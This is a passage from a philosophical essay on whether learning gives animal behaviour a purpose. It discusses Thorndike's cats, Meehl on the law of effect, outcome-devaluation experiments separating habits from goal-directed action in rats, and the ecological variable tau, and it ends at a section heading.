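Thorndike later generalised this as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so the animal is more likely to make them when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. He added that greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more.

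Thorndike also rejected the idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to produce it. A trapped cat does whatever its inherited nature and earlier experience have connected with being trapped, whether or not it helps. If one of these responses happens to end the difficulty, the cat becomes more likely to make it next time.

### Purpose as past consequences

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner used this kind of learning to explain purpose. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he proposed saying that people act because of the consequences similar behaviour has had in the past, rather than the consequences their behaviour is going to have. On this view, to say that someone opening drawers and lifting up magazines is looking for his glasses is partly to say that doing such things has turned up his glasses before. Skinner later used "selection by consequences" to name what he took to be a single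 kind of causation in natural selection, individual learning and the evolution of cultures.

Hutto and Myin also appeal to selection by consequences in individual learning. Skinner wanted past consequences to replace purposes in the science of behaviour, whereas Hutto and Myin use them to explain how an animal can have a target at all. Applied to the cat, their idea gives the prior-effect version:

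A behaviour has goal G if earlier behaviour of the same type led to G, and this is part of why the behaviour occurs now.

Under this rule, the purpose of Cat 12's last pull on the loop was to get out, because earlier pulls had opened the door and that had made the cat pull again. Unlike the recursive rule about the toolmaker, this rule does not require the earlier behaviour to have had a goal.

A hypothetical example from Thorndike shows why both parts of the rule are necessary. In four boxes, turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds respectively. Thorndike expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last. Turning the button always works in the last box, but the delay is too long for the result to affect the cat's behaviour. If the cat happened to turn that button often, it would not be doing so to get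 out.

The rule also depends on what counts as behaviour of the same type. In box A, a claw, a bite and a rub are very different movements, but they count as the same type because they all move the loop. This grouping isn't circular, since we can tell whether a loop has moved without mentioning purposes. The man looking for his glasses is a harder case. Suppose he checks the fridge, where he has never looked for anything he had lost. This resembles his earlier searches mainly in being an attempt to find something. If that is why we group them together, we have used his purpose to pick out the history that was supposed to explain it. Skinner would need some other resemblance, perhaps in how the man moves his eyes and when he stops.

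### Was the cat already trying to escape?

A critic could say that Thorndike's cats had a purpose from the start. Thorndike himself says that a cat in a box shows an impulse to escape, and we naturally describe its clawing and biting as attempts to get out. If the cat was already trying to escape, learning only gave it a better way to do so.

This is a reasonable description of most of the experiments, but it doesn't refute the prior-effect version. Under that version's rule, the goal of pulling the loop depends on what earlier pulls did, and it would be the same if the first pull had been a spasm. The critic does show that these cats aren't a pure case of purpose arising where there was none. Thorndike attributed the early struggling to heredity, so someone who thinks the struggling already aimed at escape will need to explain that aim by evolution, or by something else other than learning.

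Box Z provides a purer case. It had no loop or lever, and Thorndike opened it whenever the cat licked itself. He let other cats out for scratching themselves. A cat that licks its fur may be trying to clean itself, but it isn't trying to open a door, so the first lick did not yet have the goal that a history of being released would later give to licking. The cats still learned, and soon started licking as soon as he put them in.

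However, the cats' licking then shrank to a quick turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue, and their scratching to a brief wave of the paw. Sometimes Thorndike did not open the box after one of these gestures. The cat did not immediately try again, although it would have if it had pressed a latch and the door had stayed shut. He admitted that he did not know why.

This is a difficulty for the prior-effect version. The licks had opened the door before and became more frequent as a result, so they should have been for the sake of getting out as much as the pulls were. But we expect an animal with a goal to do something more when its first attempt fails. The licking looks less purposive than the pulling, and it is also the case in which learning most clearly started without the purpose of getting out.

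One possible reply is that the two histories differed in more than their starting points. A weak pull would not move the loop, so cats in the other boxes had often needed to pull again, and pulling again had worked. A weak lick was enough if Thorndike counted it, so the cats in box Z had had little chance to learn that a second lick might succeed after the first failed. If this is right, the history of effects also explains the lack of persistence. Thorndike did not test this, but he could have done so by sometimes requiring two licks from the beginning.

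### Ten opened doors

A small calculation shows how learning of this kind can work without any earlier purpose. Suppose that a cat in box A makes one movement after another, and that each has a chance *p* of being a pull on the loop. At the start, *p* is 0.05. Every pull opens the door and lets the cat reach the food, and this changes the chance to

*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

Each escape therefore raises *p*, the chance, by a fifth of the difference between its current value and 1. For simplicity, other movements leave *p* unchanged. After the first escape, the chance is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24. After the second, it is 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.76, or about 0.39. In general, after *n* escapes it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.90 when *n* is 10.

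| Escapes so far | Chance that the next movement is a pull | Average number of movements needed to escape | Share of the chance due to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 94% |

If every movement takes eight seconds, the average time to escape falls from 160 seconds at the start to about 9 seconds after ten escapes. Cat 12's first and last times were roughly the same as these, but the imaginary cat learns faster in between. It should take about 16 seconds on the fourth trial, when cat 12 took 60. The numbers are only an illustration, and other values would fit better.

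The calculation uses a starting chance, a rule for changing it and the fact that pulling the loop opens the door, but no earlier purpose. If the opened door had no effect on the cat, the 0.2 would be 0, and *p* would stay at 0.05 however many times the cat got out. So we can explain why the cat pulls the loop on the eleventh trial by what its earlier pulls did, without saying that any of them had a purpose.

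The prior-effect version does not give the pull a goal on the first trial, because the pull has no history yet. On the second trial, only about one in four of the cat's movements pulls the loop, but 0.19 of that 0.24 chance, or 79%, is there because the first pull opened the door. By the eleventh trial the share due to past effects is 94%. Someone who thinks that any contribution from past effects is enough will say that purpose begins at the second trial, while someone who also requires the behaviour to be reliable will choose a later one.

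Nobody has to pick the trial on which the cat's behaviour first has a purpose, just as nobody has to pick the first mammal, because the past contributes nothing to the behaviour at first and contributes more each time the cat opens the door.

A rising *p* may still seem too little to give the cat's behaviour a purpose. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes the functions of behaviour from its goals. A behaviour's function is an effect that reinforces it and so causes it to be repeated, whether or not the agent is aware of this. A goal is a representation that the agent compares with the world and acts on when the two don't match. If learning only raised *p*, the cat's pulls would have a function but no goal by his definitions. He thinks conditioning usually also leads the animal to expect a result, but he counts this expectation as only a precursor of a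 goal.

Part of the disagreement is about words, since purposive behaviour in the broad sense need not involve representation. But one of Castelfranchi's examples is a problem for the prior-effect version whichever sense we use. People who avoid doing wrong also avoid feeling guilty, and this may well reinforce their good behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they behave well in order to avoid guilt. Usually, he says, they want to avoid being bad. The prior-effect version seems to give them the wrong goal, or at least an extra one that they would sincerely disown. Radical enactivists can answer that adults have language, and therefore contentful intentions that can differ from what reinforces their behaviour. They can't give this answer for the cat, so they have to accept that its goal was whatever reinforced its pulling.

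### Dretske on what learning changes inside the animal

The calculation represents the cat as a set of chances and leaves out what happens inside it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to fill this gap in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He argued that learning recruits an internal state as a cause of movement because of what that state indicates.

Butlin (2022) illustrates the account in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When the bird sees a red pellet, its visual system goes into a certain state, which at first has no special connection with pecking. But if the bird pecks while in that state, it gets something good to eat, and after a while the state causes it to peck. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred with gravel instead, pecking would not have brought food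 and the connection would not have formed.

We can say the same about cat 12. Seeing the loop puts its visual system into some state, and pulling while in that state opens the door. Learning then connects the state to the pull. On a later trial, the sight of the loop triggers the pull only because learning has set up this connection, just as pressing a doorbell rings the bell only because an electrician has wired it. Dretske called the event that sets up the connection a structuring cause, to distinguish it from the triggering cause. What the state indicates helped to cause the connection, so it helps to explain why the cat now pulls.

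Dretske concluded that the state comes to represent what it has been recruited to indicate. He was therefore willing to call it a belief and to say that the cat acts because of what it believes. Radical enactivists can accept most of his account of the wiring, but they must reject this conclusion, because beliefs have content and they deny that the cat's state has any.

Butlin reports a serious objection to Dretske's account from Dennett, who asked why learning must set up the connection between an internal state and a movement. Evolution or an engineer can also connect the two because of what the state indicates. A thermostat has a part that bends when the room is cold and turns on the heating, and somebody wired it that way because the bending indicates cold.

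Dretske's answer, which was already in the book, relies on another distinction of Sober's. Suppose that a choir admits only people who can read music. The admission rule explains why everyone in the choir can read music, but not why Maria can. Her lessons explain that. In the same way, Dretske argued, natural selection explains why there are many animals with a certain connection and few without it, but not why this particular animal has the connection, which is due to its genes and development. What the state indicates therefore plays no part in explaining how this animal came to be wired as it is. In learning it does play a part, because the cat that pulls the loop today is the same cat whose earlier pulls opened the door. The engineer's understanding explains how the thermostat came to be wired as it is.

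The reply gives a principled reason for treating learning differently from evolution, though philosophers still dispute whether selection can explain the traits of individuals. It is also a problem for anyone who wants learning and evolution to supply purposes in the same way. On Dretske's view, what the kitten's internal states indicate does not govern its first frantic clawing, however well such clawing served its ancestors.

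Butlin applies these ideas to machine learning. He argues that training can give parts of a system functions by preserving whatever has the right effects, but that the whole system has goals only if its training is sensitive to how its outputs lead to later inputs and rewards. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over a series of actions, meets this condition, but an image classifier trained on correct labels does not, even though it satisfies Dretske's criteria.

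### Does the law of effect explain anything?

There may be a second circularity here. Cat 12's pulling increased because escape and food followed it, and psychologists call consequences that have this effect reinforcers. Skinner defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to produce the change in behaviour. If food is a reinforcer because it strengthens the responses it follows, then "the cat learned to pull the loop because food reinforced the pulling" seems to mean only that the cat learned because something happened that made it learn.

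*On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (Meehl, 1950) addressed this charge, which the psychologist Leo Postman had recently pressed. Meehl distinguished circular definitions, which use the term they are supposed to define, from circular proofs, which assume their conclusion. "A reinforcer is a stimulus that strengthens the response before it" isn't circular in the first sense, since we can find out whether an animal has begun to turn right more often without knowing anything about reinforcers. Meehl also knew of no responsible theorist who had tried to prove the law of effect by assuming it. That left the suspicion that the law is true by definition.

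To remove it, Meehl imagined a scientist from Mars who has never had any needs or satisfactions. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but eventually it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, takes it into a knotty wooden box, and brings it nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also brings the rat to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these things one at a time and finds that only the seeds make much difference, and that they matter most when the rat has not eaten for a while.

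So far he knows only that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. He then tries the seeds with other things rats can learn to do, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles, and the seeds strengthen those too. Meehl called a reinforcer that works for all learnable responses "trans-situational". His Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. The Strong Law adds that whenever learning strengthens a response, a trans-situational reinforcer is involved.

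Neither law follows from the definition of a reinforcer. Sunflower seeds could have strengthened only right turns, which would have made the Weak Law false. Meehl himself said it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box in return for food. He explained this apparent exception by the cat's overwhelming tendency to eat the liver. In the 1970s, Sara Shettleworth found that rewarding hamsters with food readily increased digging and rearing up but did little to increase face-washing. Results like hers suggest that the Weak Law needs qualifying, which a law that was true by definition never would.

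The same answer works for Thorndike's cats. Once we have seen food and freedom strengthen pulling a loop, we can predict that they will also strengthen turning a button or pressing a lever. All the cats Thorndike tested in the boxes with these devices learned to escape. If someone then asks why cat 12 pulls the loop, we can say that pulling was followed by something that strengthens many different responses in cats. Meehl compared this to explaining why a door keeps closing by saying that it has a spring. The explanation leaves out how springs work, but it gives us information we might not have had, and it could have been wrong.

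Thorndike's definition of a satisfying state of affairs provides another way to avoid the circle, but it would not suit a philosopher trying to explain purpose. He defined such a state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often does things to attain and preserve. Meehl reports that Ernest Hilgard defended this definition because it identifies satisfiers by what animals seek and avoid, not by whether they learn. That may be good enough for psychology. But doing things in order to attain a state is purposive behaviour, so a historical account that relied on this definition would explain the purpose of pulling the loop by an earlier purpose of getting food. It is therefore safer for the prior-effect version to define reinforcers by what they strengthen, even though that definition looked more circular.

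### Why the food matters to the cat

Meehl shows that we can identify reinforcers and use them in explanations without circularity. He does not explain why food matters to the cat, and does not claim to. He allows that an animal's needs may make certain things reinforcing, but argues that we discover those needs by seeing what strengthens behaviour, so we can't use them to define reinforcers at the start. Dretske's account has a similar limit, because he takes a desire for food to be, roughly, the internal state that makes food reinforcing. This tells us which state the desire is, but not why food reinforces a hungry cat's behaviour.

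Perhaps the prior-effect version doesn't need to answer this. It requires only that the effect made the behaviour recur, and biologists can explain why it did. But then it seems to count too many effects as purposes. Butlin mentions a counterexample that the philosopher Christopher Boorse raised against Wright. A hose leaks gas, and the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, so the leak continues because of its effect. Nobody would say that the hose leaks in order to poison people. One could restrict the rule to learning and natural selection, which Butlin, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, treats as processes that can supply functions. But we would still want to know what the cat has that the hose lacks. The obvious suggestion is that the cat, unlike the hose, has things that matter to it, in this case getting out and eating.

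Even when we know what reinforces an animal's behaviour, it can be hard to tell what matters to the animal. Meehl reports a preliminary finding by Wilse Webb that, in at least one kind of box where rats press a lever for food, the click of the empty food dispenser could act as a reinforcer for rats that had never had the chance to associate it with food. On the prior-effect version, these rats were pressing the lever to hear a click. Meehl wondered whether a bored rat might simply like to make something happen. If so, the purpose this version attributes to the rats is real, though we would not have guessed it. But the strengthening would look the same if the click affected the rat's nervous system without giving the rat any enjoyment or doing it any good.

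The usual next step is to say that food reinforces behaviour because animals that learned from food left more descendants. This would explain how food came to reinforce behaviour, but it would not make everything that reinforces behaviour good for the animal. Thorndike warned against equating what satisfies an animal with what is good for it, pointing out that people find overeating and drunkenness very satisfying. He suggested that learning serves the immediate interests of the nerve cells, which need not be those of the whole animal. A drinker who reaches for the bottle because of what earlier drinks did for him is certainly trying to get a drink, even if drinking is killing him.

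## A rat whose food has lost its value and the difference between habit and goal

The drinker reaches for the bottle because of what earlier drinks did for him. If drinking now makes him sick and he knows it, he might stop reaching for the bottle, or he might continue out of habit. On the prior-effect version, his reaching has the same goal before and after drinking began to make him sick, whether or not he would have stopped. Psychologists think this difference matters a great deal, and around 1980 they found a way to test for it in rats.

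### Making the pellets worthless

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, illustrate the method of outcome devaluation with an experiment that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever. They made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, and repeated this until the rats refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the other kind. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

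Rats pressed less if they had learned to avoid the pellets they used to earn than if they had learned to avoid the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now led to something nasty. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced a certain kind of pellet and that this kind was bad. The law of effect doesn't predict this, because it says that a result strengthens or weakens only the behaviour it follows, and the illness never followed a press.

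In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluing the food pellets depended on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing as before, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

Because of such results, psychologists use "goal-directed" in a narrow sense. Pressing is goal-directed if it depends on both what the rat has learned about the effect of pressing and how much the rat now values that effect, which Perez and Dickinson describe as an interaction between a belief and a desire. Otherwise the pressing is a habit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) say that in most modern accounts, the context cues a habitual response directly. They borrow the example of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have recently closed it, then realises his mistake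 and changes course.

Habits may still have a purpose in the broad sense, since the professor was surely trying to get into the building. But the rats are a problem for the prior-effect version. In the calculation for the cat in box A, the share of its pulling that was due to past effects rose from zero to 94% over ten escapes. If purpose grew with that share, rats with 500 past successes should have been at least as purposive as rats with 100. Yet in Adams's experiment, it was the rats with 500 successes that kept working for food they didn't want.

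### Equal success, different control

Both kinds of pressing satisfy the prior-effect version, because earlier presses led to pellets and this is part of why the rat presses now. One could reply that the rats' histories differed, since one group had five times as many successes as the other. Later experiments tried to remove such differences.

These experiments compared two ways of paying for presses. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it, rather as a flower has to refill with nectar between visits. Perez and Dickinson give formulas for both. Let *B* be the number of presses a minute and *Y* the number of pellets a minute. On a ratio schedule,

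*Y* = *nB*,

where *n* is the chance that a press pays off. On an interval schedule, a widely accepted formula is

*Y* = *B*/(*tB* + *a*),

where *t* is the interval set by the experimenter and *a* depends on other conditions of the experiment.

Suppose that *n* is 1/20, *t* is one minute and *a* is 1. On the ratio schedule, a rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On the interval schedule, the same change raises the rate only from about 0.95 pellets a minute to about 0.98. The rat on the interval schedule still has to press to get any pellets, but once it presses steadily, pressing faster or slower makes almost no difference to how many it gets.

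In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues compared rats trained on the two schedules. In one comparison a press was equally likely to produce a pellet for both groups, and in another the pellets arrived at the same rate. Both times, devaluing the pellets reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. Perez and Dickinson say that other laboratories have extensively replicated this effect of the schedule.

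Having a choice of actions during training seems to have a similar effect. The lecture notes *Training Effects* describe an experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) with children aged three and four. Some children could choose between two actions, each playing a different video clip. Others had only one action at a time, but performed each action as often as the first group. The experimenters then showed all the children one of the clips until they were tired of it. When both actions were available, the children who had been able to choose during training chose the action that played the other clip, while the rest performed both actions equally often.

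Dickinson had argued in 1985 that habits develop when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how often it responds and how much reward it gets. This could also explain why overtraining produces habits. A well-practised rat presses the lever at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

A defender of the prior-effect version could require not only past success but also that variations in the earlier behaviour had made a difference to the outcome. This would help to predict which rats will stop pressing, but it isn't what makes their pressing goal-directed rather than habitual. In 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross reported that temporarily inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Those rats had the same training as overtrained rats whose pressing remained habitual. The two groups differed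 in how their brains were working at the time of the test.

### How secure is the effect of overtraining?

Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' responses remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, so 500 successes do not always produce a habit. The evidence that extensive training produces habits is weaker still in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to induce habits experimentally. Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered experiment that varied how much training people received, and found no statistical evidence that more training made behaviour more habitual overall.

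People do have habits, as the professor's detour shows. Perhaps a few laboratory sessions can't create one, or perhaps people who know they are in an experiment pay too much attention to let one show. *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for the second explanation. Half the participants had to keep something in working memory during the test, and they failed more often than the others to hold back a response when a stimulus signalled an outcome no longer worth having.

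A test in which devaluation has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test that de Wit and others had used as evidence of habits in people, and found that participants had knowledge of outcomes that could have controlled their responses. Some of them may therefore have been pursuing outcomes when they seemed to be responding out of habit. If an animal presses less after devaluation, that is good evidence that its behaviour depends on the outcome, but if it presses just as much, that is weaker evidence that its behaviour doesn't.

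Most of this is compatible with the objection to the prior-effect version. The objection requires cases where past success keeps a behaviour going whatever its outcome is now worth, and the experiments on schedules in rats provide such cases. It doesn't require every habit to begin as a goal-directed action that the animal repeated too often. In Perez and Dickinson's model, a habit system and a goal-directed system both contribute to the rate of pressing, so a single rat's pressing could be partly habitual and partly goal-directed.

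### Finding out what food is worth

An animal's sensitivity to the present value of food also depends on its past experience. *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) distinguishes two processes through which hunger and thirst control what animals do. In the Pavlovian process, stimuli associated with food or drink come to affect how vigorously the animal responds. In incentive learning, the animal consumes something and learns how good or bad it is given the animal's present hunger or thirst.

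*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiments that revealed incentive learning. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar solution. An injection of lithium chloride then made them ill, either immediately, when they would associate the illness with the sugar, or after a delay. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sugar again beforehand. If the sugar had simply become a signal of illness, one pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing. The illness had instead prepared the rats to find the sugar disgusting, and they had to taste it to discover this.

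Rescorla challenged the claim that rats had to taste the food again after it was paired with illness before they would work less for it. His rats could press a lever for one outcome and pull a chain for another. After a single pairing of one outcome with illness, they performed the corresponding action less, even though they had not tasted that outcome again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's closeness to the reward mattered. In their earlier experiments, rats had to push open a panel to reach the sugar after pressing the lever, but Rescorla's apparatus had no such panel.

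To test this, they trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In the one session with sugar solution, the rats performed each action about six times a minute on average. Eight rats became ill immediately afterwards and the other eight became ill six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action about as often. In a further experiment, every rat became ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. The results suggest that the action nearest the reward is under Pavlovian control, while the earlier action depends on what the animal has learned about the reward by tasting it.

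A rat's past contributes to its goal-directed pressing in two ways. The rat learns what pressing leads to by pressing, and it learns what the result is worth by eating or drinking it, perhaps in a room with no lever. The prior-effect version includes only the history of pressing.

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) uses incentive learning to argue that rats act purposively without being aware of their reasons. In his simplified description, a rat that has become averse to sugar solution at first presses a lever for it as vigorously as a rat that likes it. The averse rat stops after the lever has delivered some sugar and the rat has shown its aversion. Butterfill thinks the rat was pressing to get sugar because it did not yet know that it no longer liked sugar.

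This may be true, but the evidence as he describes it is weaker than the evidence from the experiments. A rat with a habit would also press vigorously at first. If the lever delivers the sugar during the test, the rat could then stop because pressing has just had an unpleasant result, which the law of effect can explain. Stronger evidence comes from the rats that tasted the sugar again away from the lever. They pressed less than rats that had been just as ill after the same training but had not tasted it again. The second taste, which had not followed a press, made the difference.

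Butterfill also thinks the rat supports historical theories such as Millikan's, at least for this unreflective kind of purpose. On such a theory, pressing is appropriate for the rat because earlier pressing succeeded. But his explanation also assumes that the rat intends to get sugar solution. The history then explains why pressing suits the rat's purpose, but not how the rat came to have that purpose. A historical explanation of purpose itself would have to account for that intention too.

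### Do habits have purposes?

A historical account could count habits as purposive in a weaker sense. Some human habits owe their purpose to an earlier intention. Castelfranchi gives the example of a driver who stops automatically at a red light. She had to decide to stop when she was learning to drive, and he says that in such cases the original purpose remains, though it is "inactive and implicit". This use of the prior-purpose version is harmless because something else can explain the learner's intention. A rat that first hit the lever by accident had no earlier intention that could give its habit a purpose, so the purpose would have to come from the effects of earlier presses.

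The difficulty is that this gives the overtrained rat the goal of obtaining pellets it will not eat. The account can reduce this difficulty by describing the goal differently. Pellets strengthened the rat's pressing because they were good to eat, so we could say that its goal is food that is good to eat, and that pressing for devalued pellets is a mistake similar to the toolmaker's when picking up a coarse white stone. This seems a fair description of habits, and it allows a habit to fail to achieve its goal. But it gives the goal-directed rat the same goal, so we still have to say what that rat has that the overtrained rat lacks.

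The alternative is to add a condition about the present:

A behaviour has goal G if it occurs now partly because earlier behaviour of the same type led to G, and if it would become less frequent if the agent learned, without performing it, that G was no longer worth having.

We can call food "worth having" without assuming that the rat has a purpose, although the words may suggest one. Experimenters find out whether pellets have lost their value by offering them free and measuring how much the rat eats. They don't have to know whether the rat eats for any purpose, just as Meehl's Martian didn't have to know about needs to discover that sunflower seeds were reinforcers.

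A more worrying possibility is that the added condition makes the history redundant. Radical enactivists turned to the past because nothing in an animal's present wiring seemed to determine which effect of its behaviour was the target. But a goal-directed rat presses less when sugar pellets lose their value and keeps pressing when grain pellets do, so its present dispositions already single out sugar pellets. Habitual pressing doesn't depend on the pellets' value in this way, so we need the past to say what it is for. History would then be needed mainly to explain the behaviour that looks least purposive.

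Defenders of the historical account can answer that the devaluation test only reveals the goal, and that the rat's history makes it the goal. Suppose a rat formed by chance a minute ago with the same dispositions as Adams's rats. A strict historical account must say that its pressing has no goal, because no earlier press led to anything. That is hard to accept if the rat would stop pressing for sugar as soon as sugar disgusted it. History seems instead to explain, in most cases, how an animal acquired the dispositions that make its behaviour goal-directed. For habits, it also seems to determine what they are for.

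### Must the rat represent the pellet?

The box contains no pellets during the test. The rat's pressing still depends on what happened when it last ate one, so something in the rat has to connect the lever with that kind of pellet. Psychologists call this a representation of the outcome. It also appears to meet one of the five conditions Facchin uses, that a vehicle of content should be usable when the thing it concerns is absent.

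A radical enactivist could describe the same process without content. Training links the lever to a brain state that normally occurs when the rat eats that pellet. As long as eating the pellet has been pleasant, this state encourages pressing. Once the rat has tasted the pellet again and found it disgusting, the state discourages pressing. This fits quite well with one of the hypotheses that Balleine and colleagues describe, which derives from John Garcia's work. On this hypothesis, illness creates a latent association with the sugar, and only contact with the sugar turns this into an unpleasant experience.

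The enactivist has most difficulty describing the stage between the illness and the next taste. The rat presses for sugar that it would now dislike, and it is natural to say that it is wrong about how good the sugar is. If it is wrong in the way a belief can be wrong, its state has content. Hutto and Myin would presumably say that its responses are out of date without being false. Both descriptions predict the same pressing, so the experiments can't distinguish them. The experiments do show that a radical enactivist needs more than the animal's history and its fixed responses to what is in front of it. The explanation also needs a present state that stands in for something absent, and many philosophers would call that a representation even if it isn't a belief.

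### Holding behaviour to a standard

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, think goal-directedness should not be defined by beliefs and desires, or by any other mechanism. They want to describe the phenomenon first, so that biologists remain free to discover what explains it. They therefore use "goal-directed" much more broadly than Dickinson does, and deny that a goal-directed system must have a goal in the sense of an inner state such as an intention. On their account, goal-directed activities have in common that they can be correct or mistaken.

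One of their examples is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. The same sequence can appear on a fatty deposit in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot may block the artery. The platelets have responded as they always do, but the clot is a mistake because the goal of clotting is to prevent dangerous blood loss.

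Animals can acquire markers by learning. Hill and colleagues describe monkeys that received fruit juice if they touched a lever after a light came on. At first they touched it by chance, but eventually they pressed it as soon as they saw the light, which had become a marker for the juice. A habitual rat fits this scheme too. The lever used to be a reliable marker for good food, and after devaluation the rat responds to it mistakenly. So the proposal supports counting habits as purposive in the weaker sense. But it doesn't distinguish the rat that keeps making the mistake from the rat that avoids it, since the same standard applies to both.

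It also doesn't explain where purpose comes from. Their definition of a marker refers to something towards which the organism's behaviour is already directed. This would be circular if they were using markers to explain directedness, but they set out to describe goal-directedness before explaining it. A philosopher who wanted to use the standard of correctness as an explanation would still have to say what sets that standard.

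Hill and colleagues count clotting or feeding as correct when it is effective in the organism's environment. Other activities have to meet a standard before their effectiveness can be known. Hill and colleagues argue that a bird must build its nest to an internal standard, because it can't wait to see whether its chicks survive before deciding that the shape is right. They predict that a female zebra finch uses such a standard when she modifies the work of the male, who brings most of the material, but nobody has tested this yet.

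The evidence is better for song. A young male zebra finch practises thousands of times, and recordings from his brain show more activity in dopamine neurons when an attempt comes closer to the song he learned from his father. These neurons also respond to external rewards such as food, but here the finch receives none. The finding favours Thomson's view that a young bird stores a standard against which it corrects its singing. Whether that standard has content is a further question, but a historical account can explain how the finch acquired it. He did so by listening, and he need not have been trying to learn a song at the time.

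## A novice learning to balance a pole and the ecological account of learning

Hutto and Myin say that animals acquire new targets by learning, but they describe only in outline how this happens. They write that an organism's tendencies adjust as it "gravitates toward an optimal grip on situations", through selection by consequences within its own lifetime. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno quote this passage in *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* and argue that it leaves a large gap.

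Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno accept that ur-intentionality exists and that evolution provides the equipment for it, as Hutto and Satne hold when they appeal to what an organism's ancestors targeted. But an individual still has to develop the ability that the equipment makes possible. A child with a normal brain, for example, won't learn to speak without other people around her. Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno borrow four questions from the biologist Niko Tinbergen: what a behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it, and how it develops during an organism's life. They think radical enactivists have concentrated on function and evolution, and have no detailed account of how an individual comes to be directed at anything. They propose to take one from ecological psychology.

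### Learning what to look for

James and Eleanor Gibson founded ecological psychology in the middle of the twentieth century. They held that the light reaching a moving animal already contains patterns that can guide what it does, and they rejected the idea that the brain has to enrich poor data from the senses. They thought that learning educates the animal's attention, so that it detects more useful patterns than before.

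Ecological psychologists say that such patterns "specify" things in the environment, and radical enactivists have complained that this sounds like saying the patterns have content. In *Ecological Psychology Is Radical Enough*, Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja reply that specifying is only lawful covariation. A pattern can always vary with a property of the environment without describing that property truly or falsely.

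The best-known pattern of this kind is tau. As a ball flies straight towards a catcher, it takes up a larger and larger angle at her eye. Tau is the ratio of this angle, the ball's optical size, to the rate at which the angle is growing:

τ = θ / (rate of growth of θ).

Suppose the ball has width *s*, is at distance *d* and approaches at a steady speed *v*. Unless it is very close, θ is about *s*/*d* and grows at a rate of about *sv*/*d*². Dividing θ by its rate of growth gives *d*/*v*, the time until the ball arrives. A ball 20 cm wide, 10 metres away and moving at 5 metres a second takes up 0.02 radians, and this angle is growing by 0.01 radians a second, so tau is 2 seconds. The catcher doesn't have to know the ball's size, distance or speed. A ball twice as wide, twice as far away and twice as fast would look the same at that moment and would also arrive in 2 seconds.

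Heras-Escribano and Martínez Moreno suggest that novices go by something less reliable, such as noise or shadows. Optical size alone would be another tempting cue. Suppose one catcher closes her hand when the ball takes up 0.1 radians of her visual field, and another closes hers when tau falls to 0.4 seconds.

| Ball | Time left when θ reaches 0.1 radians | Time left when tau reaches 0.4 seconds |
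|---|---|---|
| 20 cm wide, 5 metres a second | 0.4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 20 cm wide, 10 metres a second | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 cm wide, 5 metres a second | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

With the first ball, both catchers do equally well. The catcher who relies on size will be late for the faster ball and early for the larger one, and she has no reason to change her cue until she meets balls like these.

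### A space of variables

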